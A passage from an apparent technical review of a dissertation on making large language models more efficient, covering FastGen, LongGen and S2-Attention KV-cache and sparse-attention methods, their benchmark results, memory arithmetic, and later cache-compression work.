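Removing over a third of the largest model's cache had almost no effect on its answers, but removing even a fifth of the smallest model's cache slightly lowered the quality of its answers. No model in the paper kept a win rate above 43% with about half of its cache removed, so the 50% saving "without sacrificing quality" reported in Microsoft's blog post about the paper, *LLM profiling guides KV cache optimization*, is overstated.

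The experiments give stronger support for treating heads differently. On the 30-billion-parameter model, FastGen did better with half of the cache removed than methods that applied one rule to every head did with only 15% removed.

FastGen took 360 seconds to write 16,384 tokens with the 7-billion-parameter model, 55% less than the 799 seconds a widely used Hugging Face library took. Most of that reduction came from DeepSpeed, the faster Microsoft software on which Ge and colleagues had built FastGen. DeepSpeed took 436 seconds with the full cache, and discarding parts of the cache cut that time by 17%.

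The paper appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, and won an honourable mention. The awards committee chose five outstanding papers and 11 honourable mentions from an initial pool of 44 (Choi, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024, *ICLR 2024 Outstanding Paper Awards*). It called FastGen "quite simple" but effective, and liked that it needs no retraining.

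### LongGen

A year later, Ge and a partly different group of co-authors argued that retraining was worthwhile, at least for long texts. Developers usually train an LLM on short texts, then extend its context length with less training on long ones. The model's design normally stays the same during this second stage, so engineers have to shrink the cache afterwards. LongGen introduces sparse attention during the second stage, so the model adapts to it while learning to handle long texts.

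Ge and colleagues used LongGen to extend the context of two Llama 2 models from 4K to 128K tokens. The training took 5 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what Meta had originally used to train the models. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the middle 12 of the 32 layers keep full attention. The other 20 keep only about 2K tokens, however long the text is. The researchers tried keeping either the very beginning of the text plus the most recent part, or blocks of 64 tokens at regular intervals. The two methods performed about equally well.

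The memory saving follows from the layer counts. With full attention in all 32 layers, the measured cache for 128K tokens was 69.2 GB. The 12 layers that keep full attention need 12/32 of that, or 25.95 GB. The other 20 would need 43.25 GB with full attention, but they keep only one token in 64, so they need 0.68 GB. The calculated total is 26.63 GB. Ge and colleagues measured 26.5 GB, 62% less than with full attention everywhere.

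Training at this length took 36% less time than with full attention. The finished model read prompts 1.67 times as fast and wrote answers 1.41 times as fast. LongGen saves no memory during training, because the model still has to process and store every token to learn from it.

Ge and colleagues then compared LongGen with other ways of reducing the cache, giving each method roughly the same amount of memory. In the retrieval test, known as "needle in a haystack", the model has to find one sentence hidden in a long text. BABILong is harder, because the model has to find several facts and reason from them. Its scores run from 0 to 1:

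| Method | Retrieval test | BABILong, average | BABILong at 128K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| *Trained for long texts* | | | |
| LongGen, beginning and recent tokens | 100% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| LongGen, regular blocks | 100% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| YOCO | 88% | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Sliding window | 48% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| *Discard cache entries after training* | | | |
| PyramidKV | 51% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
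| RazorAttention | 46% | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| H2O | 32% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Attention Sink | 28% | 0.17 | 0.05 |

LongGen was slightly less accurate on BABILong, a difference the retrieval test was too easy to reveal. With the 70-billion-parameter model, both versions scored 0.46 on BABILong, but LongGen scored 0.65 against 0.67 on another test of long texts.

The position of the full layers strongly affected the results. Moving the 12 full layers from the middle of the network to the top lowered the BABILong average to 0.18, and moving them to the bottom lowered it to 0.20. Alternating full and sparse layers gave 0.24. Reducing the full layers in the middle from 12 to six lowered the average by only 0.01, so 12 was a fairly cautious choice.

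Ge and colleagues use these results to argue against methods like FastGen, which start discarding cache entries only after training. When every layer discards tokens, they write, the model may have no direct way to retrieve a fact it needs later. The model also hasn't been trained to work with gaps in the text. Some of these methods are also hard to run on real servers, which store the cache in blocks and can't easily free the memory used by single tokens scattered through it.

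It is unclear how much of this applies to FastGen, because the LongGen paper cites it but did not test it. FastGen may preserve more access to distant facts than H2O because it lets some heads keep every token. It outperformed H2O in its own paper, but on short tasks. FastGen's tests of answer quality did not include long-document retrieval, and it does discard scattered tokens from a model that was not trained for this.

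The LongGen paper has since passed peer review. The ICLR website lists it among the conference's 2025 posters, though Ge's homepage still labels it a preprint.

### S2-Attention

S2-Attention builds on FastGen's finding that different heads need different tokens, but it sets in advance which tokens each head attends to. It divides the text into blocks, typically of 64 tokens, and every head attends to the most recent ones. It splits the older blocks among the heads, so that together they cover the whole text, though each attends to only part of it. With an interval of three, for example, one head attends to blocks 1, 4 and 7, the next to 2, 5 and 8, and another to 3, 6 and 9.

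If the text has N tokens, each head sees the last L of them and the interval is v, the number of tokens per head is:

L + (N − L) ÷ v

For a text of 8,192 tokens, with L = 64 and v = 16, this comes to 572, so attention needs about one-fourteenth as much arithmetic.

Doing less arithmetic does not always save time, because a GPU can calculate much faster than it can fetch data from its main memory. Fast attention software therefore copies a block of neighbouring keys and values into a small, fast memory on the chip and does as much as possible with it before fetching the next. If a head uses scattered tokens, the GPU still has to fetch nearly every block, and most of the potential saving is lost. According to Lin and colleagues, this is why sparse attention had rarely made models faster in practice. S2-Attention skips whole blocks, so the GPU never has to fetch them.

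The pattern must also let the cache discard tokens permanently. If a head skips token 2 for a while but uses it again for token 13, the cache has to hold token 2 the whole time, so skipping it saves no memory. S2-Attention avoids this by assigning blocks according to their fixed position in the text, so a head never returns to a block it has dropped.

The dissertation abstract reports speed-ups of 15.9 times for the attention calculation alone and 4.5 times for the whole process of reading a prompt and writing an answer in vLLM, a popular program for serving LLMs. Both figures are for models with 7 billion parameters and compare S2-Attention with FlashAttention-2, standard software that computes full attention efficiently.

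These results are also for very long texts, and the gains are smaller for short ones. In the first version of the paper by Lin and colleagues, the 4.5-fold speed-up came with prompts of 256K tokens, while the speed-up with the shortest prompts was only 1.1-fold. Training a 7-billion-parameter model was 2.47 times as fast at 128K tokens but only 1.12 times as fast at 8K, because attention makes up a small part of the work when texts are short.

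To test quality, Lin and colleagues trained several 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch on 300 billion tokens each. Their best sparse model, which kept full attention in two layers, found a hidden passkey 94.1% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the ordinary model. The sparse model was less than one percentage point behind on three other tasks. When all the heads used the same blocks, the passkey score fell to 74.1%, which is good evidence for giving heads different blocks.

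Longer texts required more than two full layers. When Lin and colleagues adapted the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 128K tokens, it failed the retrieval test with two or four full layers and passed with eight or 12, depending on the interval between blocks. LongGen, released three months later, also uses 12.

Lin and colleagues presented S2-Attention at an ICLR 2025 workshop on sparsity in LLMs. Most of them worked at Microsoft, which has used a very similar design in a released model, phi-3-small. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), the model gives each attention head a different pattern of blocks and alternates full and sparse attention layers.

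### Later work on cache compression

Later research also gave heads different amounts of cache. In *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that some heads are much more sensitive than others to a smaller cache, and that the ranking of heads by sensitivity stays similar from text to text. They therefore set each head's share once per model, whereas FastGen chooses a rule again for every prompt.

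Removing tokens shrinks the sum in the attention formula, so the old text counts for too little when new tokens arrive. Zweiger and colleagues correct for this by giving each remaining key extra weight, as if it stood for several of the originals, and calculating new value vectors to go with it. On some datasets this made the cache 50 times smaller within seconds, with little loss of quality. They agree with the LongGen paper that methods which only discard tokens get much worse at high compression. They write that deployed systems still mostly summarise old text or drop it.

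Later work has also mixed full and sparse layers. In the model that *HySparse* (2026) describes, several sparse layers follow each full one. The full layer selects the important blocks, and the sparse layers reuse that selection and the full layer's cache. This spreads the full layers through the network, which worked less well than putting them in the middle when Ge and colleagues tried both. The two results don't conflict, because LongGen's sparse layers used fixed positions and didn't reuse the full layers' selections or cache.

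The newer methods often choose blocks by their content. In the usual procedure, as *AB-Sparse* (2026) describes it, the system represents each block by one summary vector, compares the current query with all the summaries, and uses only the blocks that match best. Large blocks make the summaries imprecise, and small ones make the search slow. Block-based methods have become popular partly because they fit the way servers already store the cache.

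Choosing blocks by content makes memory access a problem again, since neighbouring tokens may need different blocks. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026), from November, groups the queries that use the same block and processes them together. Otherwise the GPU might process a block for queries that don't use it, which would reduce the saving in computation.

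### What the dissertation leaves out

In the abstract, Ge presents the three methods as connected parts of one framework for efficient LLMs and does not mention MART.
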